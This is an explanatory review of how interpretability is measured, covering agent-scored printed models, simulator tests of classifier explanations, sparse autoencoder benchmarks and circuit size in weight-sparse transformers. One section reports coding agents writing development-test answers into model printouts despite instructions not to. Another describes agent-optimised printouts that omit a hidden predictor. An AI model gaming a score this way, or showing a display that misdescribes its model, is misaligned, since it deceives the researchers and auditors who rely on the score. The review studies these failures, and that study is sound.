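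Singh and colleagues attribute many of the drops to GPT-5.4 refusing to answer when the printout lacked the necessary information, while GPT-4o sometimes answered anyway and was occasionally right by chance. If that is correct, some of GPT-4o's marks for the models with complicated printouts came from lucky guesses. Repeating the tests with an empty printout would show how many marks a reader can get by guessing.

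The choice of reader also affected what the search produced. When GPT-5.4 scored the models throughout a run, the agent favoured regularised linear models and compact trees over the piecewise-linear and additive models that had done well with GPT-4o. The best new model scored 0.73 on the held-back tests, compared with 0.69 for ordinary least squares, a much less striking improvement in readability. Researchers who use the score to select models will tend to get ones suited to their reader.

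### Help for data-analysis agents

A better test of usefulness is whether readable models improve analyses. Singh and colleagues used BLADE, a benchmark of 13 data sets, each with a research question and an analysis by experts. They gave four data-analysis agents a package of ten models from the search and asked GPT-4o to grade each agent's analysis from 1 to 10 for correctness, completeness and clarity.

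| Agent | Standard tools | With the new package | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.36 | 7.52 | 73% |
| Copilot with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.37 | 7.90 | 47% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 6.16 | 8.15 | 32% |
| Codex with GPT-5.3 | 8.09 | 8.73 | 8% |

Pointing agents to a package doesn't seem to explain the gains by itself. When the instructions pointed to one of two established packages of interpretable models instead, the average grades of both Copilot agents and Codex changed by less than 4%. Singh and colleagues state that every agent improved on all 13 data sets, but their detailed results show that one agent fell slightly, from 7.9 to 7.7, on the California schools data.

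The grades support the claim that the package helps agents, especially weaker ones. They provide less support for the interpretability score, because the experiment compared whole packages rather than models with higher and lower scores. GPT-4o also did the grading and was the reader in most of the searches, so any preference it has for a particular style of output could have influenced both the grades and the searches. The judge had expert analyses to compare against, but they don't rule this out.

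### Printing the answers

A program that searches for models with a high score can find ways to raise the score without making the models easier to understand. Singh and colleagues anticipated this and told the coding agents not to write the test answers into the models. Some of the resulting models' printouts still contained answers to the development tests, most prominently in a run with Codex at its highest reasoning setting.

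These models stood out on the held-back tests because they scored much lower on questions the agent hadn't seen. After Singh and colleagues excluded the suspicious cases, the correlation between the development and held-back scores was 0.65 for the remaining models. The two sets had different mixes of questions, which probably lowered the correlation somewhat.

Held-back questions work well against memorised answers, since an answer to one question rarely helps with another. They work less well against a printout that suits this type of question but misdescribes the model. Detecting that requires comparing the printout with the code that makes the predictions.

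### A simple equation over a hidden predictor

HingeEBM first adds up hinges, the half-flat, half-sloping pieces that MARS also uses. If this leaves enough variation unexplained, a second stage fits an explainable boosting machine to the remaining errors and adds its output to the prediction. The printout leaves out the second stage and replaces each feature's hinges with a single slope, which is exact only above the highest hinge point in use.

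Singh and colleagues give an example with data from the function 2x0 + 0.5x1 + f(x2), where f(x2) is 1.5x2 when x2 is positive and 0.3x2 otherwise. HingeEBM prints

y = 1.9688 × x0 + 0.5194 × x1 + 1.5351 × x2 − 0.1190

With x0 and x1 at 0 and x2 at 2, the equation gives 2.95, close to the true value of 3. With x2 at −2, it gives −3.19, while the true value is −0.6. The paper says that the hidden part captures the change of slope, so the model's own prediction should be much nearer to −0.6. A reader who works through the printed equation without a mistake will therefore be badly wrong about the model for many negative values of x2. (The paper describes the printed slope as approximating the average effect of x2, but 1.54 is close to the slope for positive values alone. The average of the two slopes is 0.9.)

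HingeEBM's printout is headed "Ridge Regression", but HingeEBM is not a ridge regression. An auditor who trusted the heading would think the printout showed the whole model.

Eight of the ten successful models that Singh and colleagues highlight share this design, with a display that the agent optimised separately from the predictor. TeacherStudentRuleSpline, which has the highest score in the table above, predicts batches of cases with boosted trees but prints a short equation. Another model adds a hidden random forest to a printed linear model. Singh and colleagues present the separation as a design pattern and describe the hidden components in the paper, but someone who sees only the printout cannot know about them.

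The tests penalise a misleading printout only when it leads to a wrong answer on the questions asked. On linear synthetic data, the hidden part contributes little, and the equation predicts the model's output well. On a more complicated real data set, the hidden part may account for much of the accuracy. HingeEBM may therefore be near the top of both scales because it pairs a readable equation with an accurate predictor that the equation doesn't describe.

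The four-leaf tree, which a printout can show in full, also scored 0.71. This tie compares how well a language model answers these questions from the two printouts, but it doesn't show that the two models are equally transparent. HingeEBM's printout is in effect a surrogate, like the simple models that LIME fits around a prediction, and it needs a figure for fidelity. One could calculate how closely the printed equation matches HingeEBM's predictions on each of the 65 data sets, or rank the equation itself by accuracy so that both scores describe the same object.

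The BLADE results don't settle whether a reader can predict the model, because a useful summary can still be incomplete. On a data set about mortgage lending, HingeEBM's printed coefficients helped agents notice a small effect of gender, and the average grade of the agent that used Gemini rose from 4.6 to 8.6. But the printed coefficient omits anything the hidden stage adds or subtracts, which could matter when investigating whether the model treats men and women differently.

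### Predicting a classifier without reading the explanation

A reader can also predict a model correctly without using the display. The clearest evidence comes from *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), which tests explanations of text classifiers, models that assign a text to a category such as an occupation or an emotion. *ConSim* tested explanations based on concepts, which are patterns in a network's internal activity that the researchers describe with a few related words.

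A language model, called the simulator, first receives a description of the classification task and perhaps the concepts that matter for each category. It then receives example texts with the classifier's answers. Finally, it predicts the classifier's answers for new texts, which come without explanations because those could reveal the answers. The score is the share of correct predictions.

The test is cheap, at about $7 for 24,560 experimental settings with GPT-4o-mini. Scores are comparable only within a setting, with the same data, classifier and simulator, so Poché and colleagues ranked the explanation methods by how often each one beat the others across settings. Three simulators gave similar rankings. But when the categories had their real names, explanations made no detectable difference to GPT-4o-mini's score. The researchers suspected that it was taking a shortcut by classifying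 the texts itself. When they replaced names such as "surgeon" with labels such as "Class_0", explanations clearly helped.

The follow-up *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, September 2026) examined this shortcut with six data sets, four simulators and two more kinds of explanation. The test texts were chosen so that the classifier was right about exactly half of them, so a simulator that always gave the true category would score 0.5. Simulators given only the task description and category names, without examples or explanations, scored above 0.7 on several data sets, which requires matching at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Presumably many of the texts the classifier got wrong were ambiguous, and the simulators misread them in the same way.

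The simulators identified the true sentiment of film reviews more than 90% of the time from the task description alone, but matched the classifier only 45% to 53% of the time. They had judged the sentiment themselves instead of predicting the classifier's output. Telling a simulator to reproduce another classifier's output, even where it disagreed, generally lowered its score.

With real category names, concept explanations typically raised the scores of three simulators by one to three percentage points. The fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, did worse with explanations than without. The content of an explanation could make almost no difference to the score. In a task that involved distinguishing dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the main concept for dentists with words such as "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth". Another listed "Scholarship", "Ph.D." and "Professor" as evidence that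 someone was not a dentist. Both methods had an average score of 0.712.

Hiding the names creates a different problem. Poché and colleagues added a baseline explanation in which each concept is just the name of a category, deliberately leaving out any information about how the classifier works. The simulator can use it to infer that Class_0 means "surgeon" and then classify the texts itself. With the names hidden, this baseline scored 2 points higher than the best real explanation method and 14 points higher than no explanation. With the names visible, it was no better than no explanation.

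The follow-up doesn't establish that simulators ignore explanations. Differences were clearest for subtle emotions such as anger and annoyance, where it is hard to do well by classifying the text directly. All four simulators were fairly small, with at most 15 billion parameters, and answered without extended reasoning. Larger simulators might follow the explanations more closely, or be even better at the underlying task.

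### What carries over to synthetic functions

Readers mostly can't pass the tests of Singh and colleagues by solving the task directly. General knowledge may be enough to recognise a positive film review, but not to work out what an unseen model predicts when x0 is 2. The features have no meaningful names, and many questions require a number within a narrow tolerance. The 0.7 that simulators achieved without explanations is therefore no reason to dismiss HingeEBM's 0.71.

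A reader can still answer some questions correctly by guessing, particularly those that ask for a yes or no, a direction of change, or the more important of two features. GPT-4o got some answers right by luck. Subtracting the score for an empty printout, as in the formula for gain, would correct for this.

Leakage carries over more directly to printed models. A printout that lists test answers is much like an explanation that names the hidden categories, because both help the reader score well without describing how the model reaches its predictions. Poché and colleagues recommend including a leaky baseline in any test with hidden names, and tests of printed models could include one too. This baseline might list a few hundred inputs with the model's predictions and nothing else. If readers scored nearly as well on point simulation with this list as with a real description, point simulation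 would be measuring their ability to find a similar case in a list.

Synthetic functions have meaningless features, which prevent a reader from relying on outside knowledge. Lage and colleagues used imaginary aliens in their experiments with people for the same reason. But this also rules out useful knowledge, such as the medical knowledge that lets a doctor reading a stroke model notice that a coefficient has the wrong sign. A test with features named x0 and x1 can't measure how much meaningful parts help a reader, and with real names, readers could again make predictions from outside knowledge instead of from the model. One solution is to test mainly on cases where the model departs from what an informed reader would expect, which resembles the recommendation by Poché and colleagues to include more of the classifier's mistakes.

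### Whether people would give the same ranking

Nobody knows how closely the agent interpretability score matches human understanding. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the question to future user studies. The score therefore can't be used as a proxy for human readers, though this isn't a flaw in the measure as they define it, because they aimed to build tools for agents.

There are reasons to expect people's results to differ from a language model's. People usually read an explainable boosting machine as a set of plotted curves, while a language model in these tests gets long tables of numbers. The explainable boosting machine's low score may therefore reflect the text format more than anything a person would find difficult. Boredom could also affect a person working through a twelve-term sum, but not a language model. The score ignores time, although the human studies of rule-based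 models found that complexity affected time more clearly than accuracy. People in the study by Slack and colleagues did clearly better with trees than with a linear classifier, whereas GPT-4o's scores put ordinary least squares slightly ahead of the eight-leaf tree. The models and questions were too different for these results to contradict each other, but the results give no sign of agreement.

Evidence from other tests is mixed. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) used language models to repeat a human study of two kinds of explanation, and reproduced most of its conclusions. The agreement depended on which language model was used and on details such as whether it had access to its earlier answers. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* treats a positive correlation between automated simulatability and human judgements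 of usefulness as established. The ConSim paper is more cautious, stating that there is "no actual proof" that people would rank its explanation methods in the same order. The more cautious view seems right, because one reproduced study is weak evidence for a general claim.

Work outside interpretability gives a further reason for caution. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports that language models don't react as people do to small rewordings that change the meaning of a question. If that holds for printed models, an agent that adjusts a display to suit a language model may make changes that don't help a person. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks, which involved getting help from an AI agent. The simulated users were more uniform and cooperative, and those that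 also rated the agent often rated it more favourably than people did.

Singh and colleagues suggest that more accurate simulations of human users could eventually make automated scores match human judgement. Checking that would still require people to take the tests at least once. In a small experiment, people could answer a sample of the 157 held-back questions using printouts of a linear model, a small tree, an explainable boosting machine and HingeEBM. Another group would need to see the explainable boosting machine as plotted curves, because the printout may have put that model at a disadvantage.

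## Measuring the parts of neural networks

A reader can work through a small decision tree or a short equation on a single page, but not a large neural network. Gemma-2-2B, a fairly small language model from Google, has more than two billion parameters. Counting them measures the model's size but not whether it has learned anything, because a network with random weights has the same number of parameters as the same network after training and performs the same operations on each input.

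Researchers in mechanistic interpretability extract parts of a network and score how interpretable those parts are. It isn't obvious which parts to extract. As Gauderis and colleagues point out, knowing everything about a network's lowest-level components doesn't explain its behaviour, and the boundaries between layers may not match the steps of its computation.

### Neurons, features and circuits

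Most language models are transformers, networks that split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. At each layer, a transformer has a list of numbers, called an activation vector, for each token. The obvious parts to examine are the neurons, or individual hidden units, but many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. One proposed reason is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than its activation vector has numbers by giving each concept its own direction, called a feature. This can work if only a few concepts are present at a time.

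A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to recover the features. In the basic form that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, describe, it takes an activation vector x and computes

z = max(0, W·x + b)

x̂ = D·z + c

Each entry of z is a latent, and each latent has its own direction, a column of D. There are usually many times more latents than numbers in x. Training minimises

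‖x − x̂‖² + λ × ‖z‖₁

so the autoencoder has to rebuild x accurately while using few latents. A circuit is a different kind of part: a subset of the network's units, together with the connections between them, that performs a particular task.

A network can be split into parts in many ways, and the choice can change the average number of active parts even though the network stays the same. In the majority network, if the hidden units are the parts, h1 fires when at least two features are 1, and h2 fires when all three are. An autoencoder could instead use the directions (1, 0) and (2, 1), the only non-zero values that the pair (h1, h2) takes, with latents max(0, h1 − 2·h2) and h2. The first latent fires only when exactly two features are 1. Both versions describe the hidden layer perfectly, but the average number of active parts over the eight inputs is 0.625 with the hidden units and 0.5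 with the latents.

### Active features and reconstruction error

Developers of sparse autoencoders mostly report two numbers. One is the L0 norm, here the average number of non-zero latents per token. The other measures how well x̂ replaces x. It may be the explained variance, which is the share of the variation in x that the reconstruction captures, or the loss recovered:

loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

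H is the network's usual loss, a penalty for giving the actual next token a low probability. H* is its loss when x̂ replaces x, and H₀ is its loss when zeros replace x. If H, H* and H₀ are 2, 2.4 and 10, the loss recovered is 0.95.

An experimenter can calculate these numbers for any network with activation vectors, after choosing a layer, a body of text, a dictionary size and a sparsity penalty. They are suited to comparing two autoencoders on the same layer. If two different networks each have forty active latents, the tie means little, because the latents come from different dictionaries for different vectors. Even on one layer, good numbers don't guarantee a useful description. Karvonen and colleagues note that an infinitely large autoencoder could in theory act as a lookup table, reconstructing everything perfectly with one active latent per token.

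SAEBench tests whether these numbers predict anything that practitioners want. It covers over 200 autoencoders of seven designs, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents, trained on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B or of Pythia-160M, a much smaller language model. Its eight measures cover reconstruction, ease of description and several practical or diagnostic tasks. In one task, RAVEL, the experimenter edits latents to make the network place Paris in Japan, then checks whether it still associates Paris with the French language.

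The designs that reconstructed activations better at a given sparsity didn't reliably do better on the other measures. Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn concepts at several levels of generality, reconstructed activations worse than the leading designs but did best on five of the eight measures in the usual range of sparsity. The original design with the L1 penalty did worst on reconstruction and was also behind on most of the practical measures. Reconstruction therefore seems more useful for identifying a poor design than for choosing among good ones.

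One of the five measures concerns feature absorption, which the majority network also illustrates. "All three features are 1" implies "at least two are 1", so an autoencoder can use one fewer active latent by replacing the broader concept with "exactly two". On real text, absorption can produce a latent that fires on nearly every word beginning with S but skips a few for no apparent reason. Larger dictionaries improved reconstruction and made latents easier to describe, but they worsened absorption for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka. Karvonen and colleagues concluded that combining the measures into one score would require arbitrary weights.

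Some of the practical measures also have problems. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six measures from the suite, which he had helped to build. Two of them check whether deleting a few latents removes one concept while leaving others intact. At some settings, both scores got worse as an autoencoder trained for longer, and Chanin recommends against using either. These two are among the five measures on which Matryoshka did best, so the case for Matryoshka rests on the other three, one of which, absorption, Chanin didn't audit.

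He also trained four Matryoshka variants, which differed in one setting, three times each. Only seven of 34 metrics showed differences between the variants that were larger than random variation, and four of those seven were reconstruction metrics. These traditional metrics are thus among the most precise available, though that doesn't show they are valid.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) tested validity with artificial activations whose true features were known. Each activation combined about 20 of 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. In the more realistic version, some features were much more common than others. Four autoencoder designs all reached an explained variance of about 0.71, so reconstruction did not distinguish them, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, while the fourth recovered 43%. The missing features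 were mostly the rare ones.

### Scoring a description of each part

An automated explanation score measures how well a written description of a part predicts when it fires. In a typical version, used by Korznikov and colleagues, the language model GPT-4o-mini reads up to 15 passages that activate a latent most strongly and writes a short description, such as "terms related to measurements and quantities". A separate copy then receives the description and 100 new passages, half of which activate the latent, and predicts which ones do. The score is its accuracy, so guessing gives 0.5. The test resembles the agent interpretability score, except that the reader predicts one part of a network instead of the whole model.

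This method works for neurons as well as latents, in any network whose inputs the language model can read. The experimenter has to choose the parts, the text, the models that write and test the descriptions, and how to sample the test passages. The sampling can change the scores a good deal. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models (2023)* reports significantly lower scores when the test used only random passages than when it also included those with the strongest activations. A description may fit the strongest activations but miss weaker ones.

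The score is fairly stable when the procedure stays fixed. Chanin scored one autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B five times and got a mean of 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004. By his calculation, two single scores must differ by about 0.016 for the difference to be reliable. He couldn't compare the scores with true features, because the artificial features in his tests had no meaning in words.

### Trained and untrained networks

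If an average explanation score measured how far researchers understand what a network has learned, an untrained network should do badly. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, checked this with the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on five versions of each model:

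- the ordinary trained network
- the network as it was before training
- a network with all its weights replaced by random numbers of similar size
- the same, but keeping the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input
- a control in which every occurrence of a token got a fresh random vector

A Llama model with 70 billion parameters wrote and tested descriptions of 100 latents sampled from each autoencoder. In the main test, the model received passages with certain tokens marked and predicted whether these were the tokens that activated the latent.

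In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Standard reconstruction metrics were also broadly similar for the two networks. Loss recovered is not informative in this comparison, because a random network predicts text very badly with or without the reconstruction. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models, and earlier work on one-layer transformers had found that explanation scores separated trained from random networks. The result therefore holds for the larger networks, where researchers most need the scores, but not for every network.

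The descriptions show how an untrained network can score well. One latent in the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model fired on the word "papers", and the language model described it correctly. A network with random weights still processes each occurrence of a word similarly, so an autoencoder can find a direction for it. The control removes this consistency. Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks preserve the sparse structure of text or even amplify it, but they couldn't determine from their small simulations which effect matters more.

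Heap and colleagues did find a difference in how specific the latents were. For each latent, they calculated the entropy of its activity over tokens, which is low if the latent responds to a single token and high if it responds to many. In trained networks, entropy rose in later layers, and some latents had both high entropy and a high explanation score. Latents in random networks usually responded to one or a few tokens, and those that responded to more were harder to describe. Reporting entropy alongside the explanation score would therefore show much of the difference that average scores miss, although Heap and colleagues don't claim that entropy measures abstractness directly.

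If the explanation score only measures how well a reader can tell when a part fires, it is right to rate a latent for "papers" highly, since that latent is easy to describe. But the tie is a problem for anyone who takes a high average to mean that the network's computation is understandable. This mistake is possible even in the majority example, where a random unit such as max(0, x1 − x2 − x3) fires only on the input (1, 0, 0). The unit can be described perfectly, but it contributes nothing to finding a majority.

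Korznikov and colleagues ran a related test a year later, keeping the trained language model and randomising parts of the autoencoder. In one version, each latent's direction could move only slightly from its random starting point during training. This version scored 0.88 for explanations on Gemma-2-2B, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary autoencoder of the same design. The gap is hardly larger than the 0.016 that Chanin found necessary for a different autoencoder on the same layer.

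This baseline is only partly random, because training could move each direction as long as it kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. That allows a turn of about 37 degrees, at which point a component 0.6 times the direction's length depends on training. Versions with completely frozen parts are a cleaner test, and they did worse on some measures. In one design, explained variance fell from 0.85 to 0.58 when the directions were frozen, and to 0.60 when the weights that decide when latents fire were frozen instead. In another design with those firing weights frozen, only about 30% of latents had explanation scores above 0.7, so explanation scores do respond when the firing patterns are random. The experiment is a good reason to require such baselines, but a weaker reason to consider trained and random autoencoders equivalent.

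### The same test on two networks

*Sparse Transformer (2026)*, from October, uses an explanation score to compare networks directly, scoring their neurons without an autoencoder. The sparse transformer allows only its most active neurons to fire. GPT-4o-mini described 100 random neurons from each network and classified 20 new passages per neuron, half of which activated the neuron. The table also includes the autoencoder results from Korznikov and colleagues. Guessing would score 0.5 in every row.

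| Network | Part described | Explanation score |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse transformer | Neurons | 0.866 |
| Dense transformer of the same width | Neurons | 0.667 |
| Dense transformer with the same loss | Neurons | 0.605 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Latents of an ordinary autoencoder | 0.90 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Latents with nearly random directions | 0.88 |

The first three rows use the same parts and the same test, so they compare the networks themselves. The sparse transformer's neurons score higher than those of a dense network of equal width, which shows that the advantage comes from sparse activity and not from having more neurons. But Gemma is also dense, and its autoencoder latents score about as well as the sparse transformer's neurons, so a dense network's low score for neurons may show only that neurons are the wrong parts to describe. The latents and the neurons were tested on different passages,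 so the exact order of their scores is not meaningful. The sparse transformer does have a practical advantage, because it computes with the parts being described, whereas an autoencoder adds a layer of approximation.

This kind of comparison also needs the control that Heap and colleagues used, an untrained model. An untrained sparse transformer might have neurons that respond to single words, so its score would show how much of the 0.866 comes from training.

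### The size of a circuit

Readable neurons are of limited use if nobody can follow how they work together. Circuit size measures how hard that is for one task at a time. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) uses circuit size to compare ordinary networks with ones designed to have few connections. The OpenAI researchers trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest networks, about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero.

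They then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the network chooses between two continuations. In one, it must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, a pruning algorithm looked for the smallest set of nodes that kept the loss at 0.15, equivalent to a probability of roughly 86% for the right continuation. A node is a neuron or a single channel through which a layer reads or writes information. To delete one, the algorithm fixed its activation at the average over the training data. The score was the geometric mean, across tasks, of the number of edges, which are the non-zero weights between the remaining nodes.

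Circuits in a sparse network were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense network with the same loss on general code. Removing only the nodes in a circuit badly damaged performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. Larger networks with the same number of non-zero weights had smaller circuits and predicted code better.

The smallest circuits were simple enough to read. The one for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine edges. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another detects whether it is single or double, and an attention step, which copies information between tokens, carries the type to the end of the string. Another circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes, and they found these mistakes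 in the full network and in dense networks of similar ability. A successful prediction is better evidence of understanding than a low edge count. Gao and colleagues call circuit size only a proxy for interpretability. They interpreted three circuits by hand, and each took about a day of a researcher's time.

Circuit size can be measured in any neural network whose units an experimenter can switch off one at a time. The experimenter must first choose the tasks, the nodes, the required performance and the method of deletion. In the majority network, fixing h2 at its average of 1/8 makes the output −0.125, 0.875 or 1.875. If the task is to answer yes when the output exceeds 0.5, every answer is still correct, and the circuit consists of h1 with four of the eight connections. This circuit is equivalent to the linear rule with a threshold of 1.625. If the task is to reproduce the exact output,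 the circuit needs both units and all eight connections.

*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability (2024)* points out that circuit analysis starts by fixing the smallest units, and that different analyses can find different circuits for the same behaviour. Gao and colleagues used the same definitions for both networks, so their measure compares the networks and not just decompositions of them. But the comparison depends on using neurons and channels as the nodes, and a dense network might have much smaller circuits if the nodes were autoencoder latents.

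The edge count also favours sparse networks, which may exaggerate the difference. The algorithm removes nodes, not individual edges, and in a dense network nearly every pair of nodes in connected layers has a non-zero weight between them. Sixteen nodes that each connect to sixteen others have 256 edges, while sixteen nodes with one connection each have 16. A 16-fold gap could therefore arise with equal numbers of nodes, even if most of the dense network's connections were too weak to matter. Gao and colleagues say pruning edges directly would be better. Leaving negligible edges out of the count would show how much of the gap remained.

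### Finding the smallest circuit

Comparing the sizes of the smallest circuits also requires finding them. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies how hard this is for multilayer perceptrons, which are components of transformers. In one of the problems it studies, a program receives a network, a single input and a size limit, and must find a circuit within that limit that produces the same output as the whole network for that input.

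Many versions of this problem are NP-hard, and some are in harder classes. They remain hard even for shallow networks. If the standard assumptions of complexity theory hold, then for many of these problems no efficient algorithm can guarantee a circuit whose size is within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one, or arbitrarily close to it in percentage terms. These are worst-case results, and the problems may be easier for trained networks. Adolfi and colleagues still think the results help explain why existing search methods often disagree or find circuits that don't behave like the full network.

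An easier goal is a quasi-minimal circuit, which works and contains at least one neuron whose removal would break it. For a single input, a program can find one by putting the neurons in any order and keeping only the first k. The circuit works with all the neurons and fails with none, so there must be some k where adding the kth neuron turns a failing circuit into a working one. With 1,000 neurons, binary search finds such a k in about ten tests. That neuron is useful to someone who wants to change the network's behaviour. But the circuit may contain hundreds of unnecessary neurons, and its size can't serve as a score because it depends on the order chosen.

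Gao and colleagues also found their circuits with an approximate search, so the sizes they measured are upper limits on the smallest possible sizes. The search left some unnecessary nodes, which they removed by hand from the circuits they studied closely. If it leaves more unnecessary nodes in dense networks than in sparse ones, the search accounts for part of the 16-fold difference in circuit size. Search errors alone probably don't explain a difference that large, but a difference of 20% between two networks would be hard to interpret.

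### From sparse networks to ordinary ones

The sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than dense networks of the same ability, so nobody is likely to build a leading language model this way. Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two by training a sparse network alongside an existing dense one, with maps that translate activations between them at every layer. When they changed the sparse network's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense network became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. The effect was weaker on a second task. If this works more widely, a small circuit could help explain an ordinary network, but its size would still be a property of the sparse network and the maps.

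*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable (2026)* tests whether each weight has its own explanation, using sparse networks, a dense counterpart to one of them, and the dense Pythia-70M. A substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in the sparse networks passed the test, far more than in the dense ones. The paper also counts weights of zero as trivially interpretable, so a network in which 999 of every 1,000 weights are zero would score at least 99.9%, whether or not any of its other weights passed. The share of non-zero weights that pass is therefore a fairer way to compare two networks, though it treats a weight used in one circuit the same as a weight used in many.
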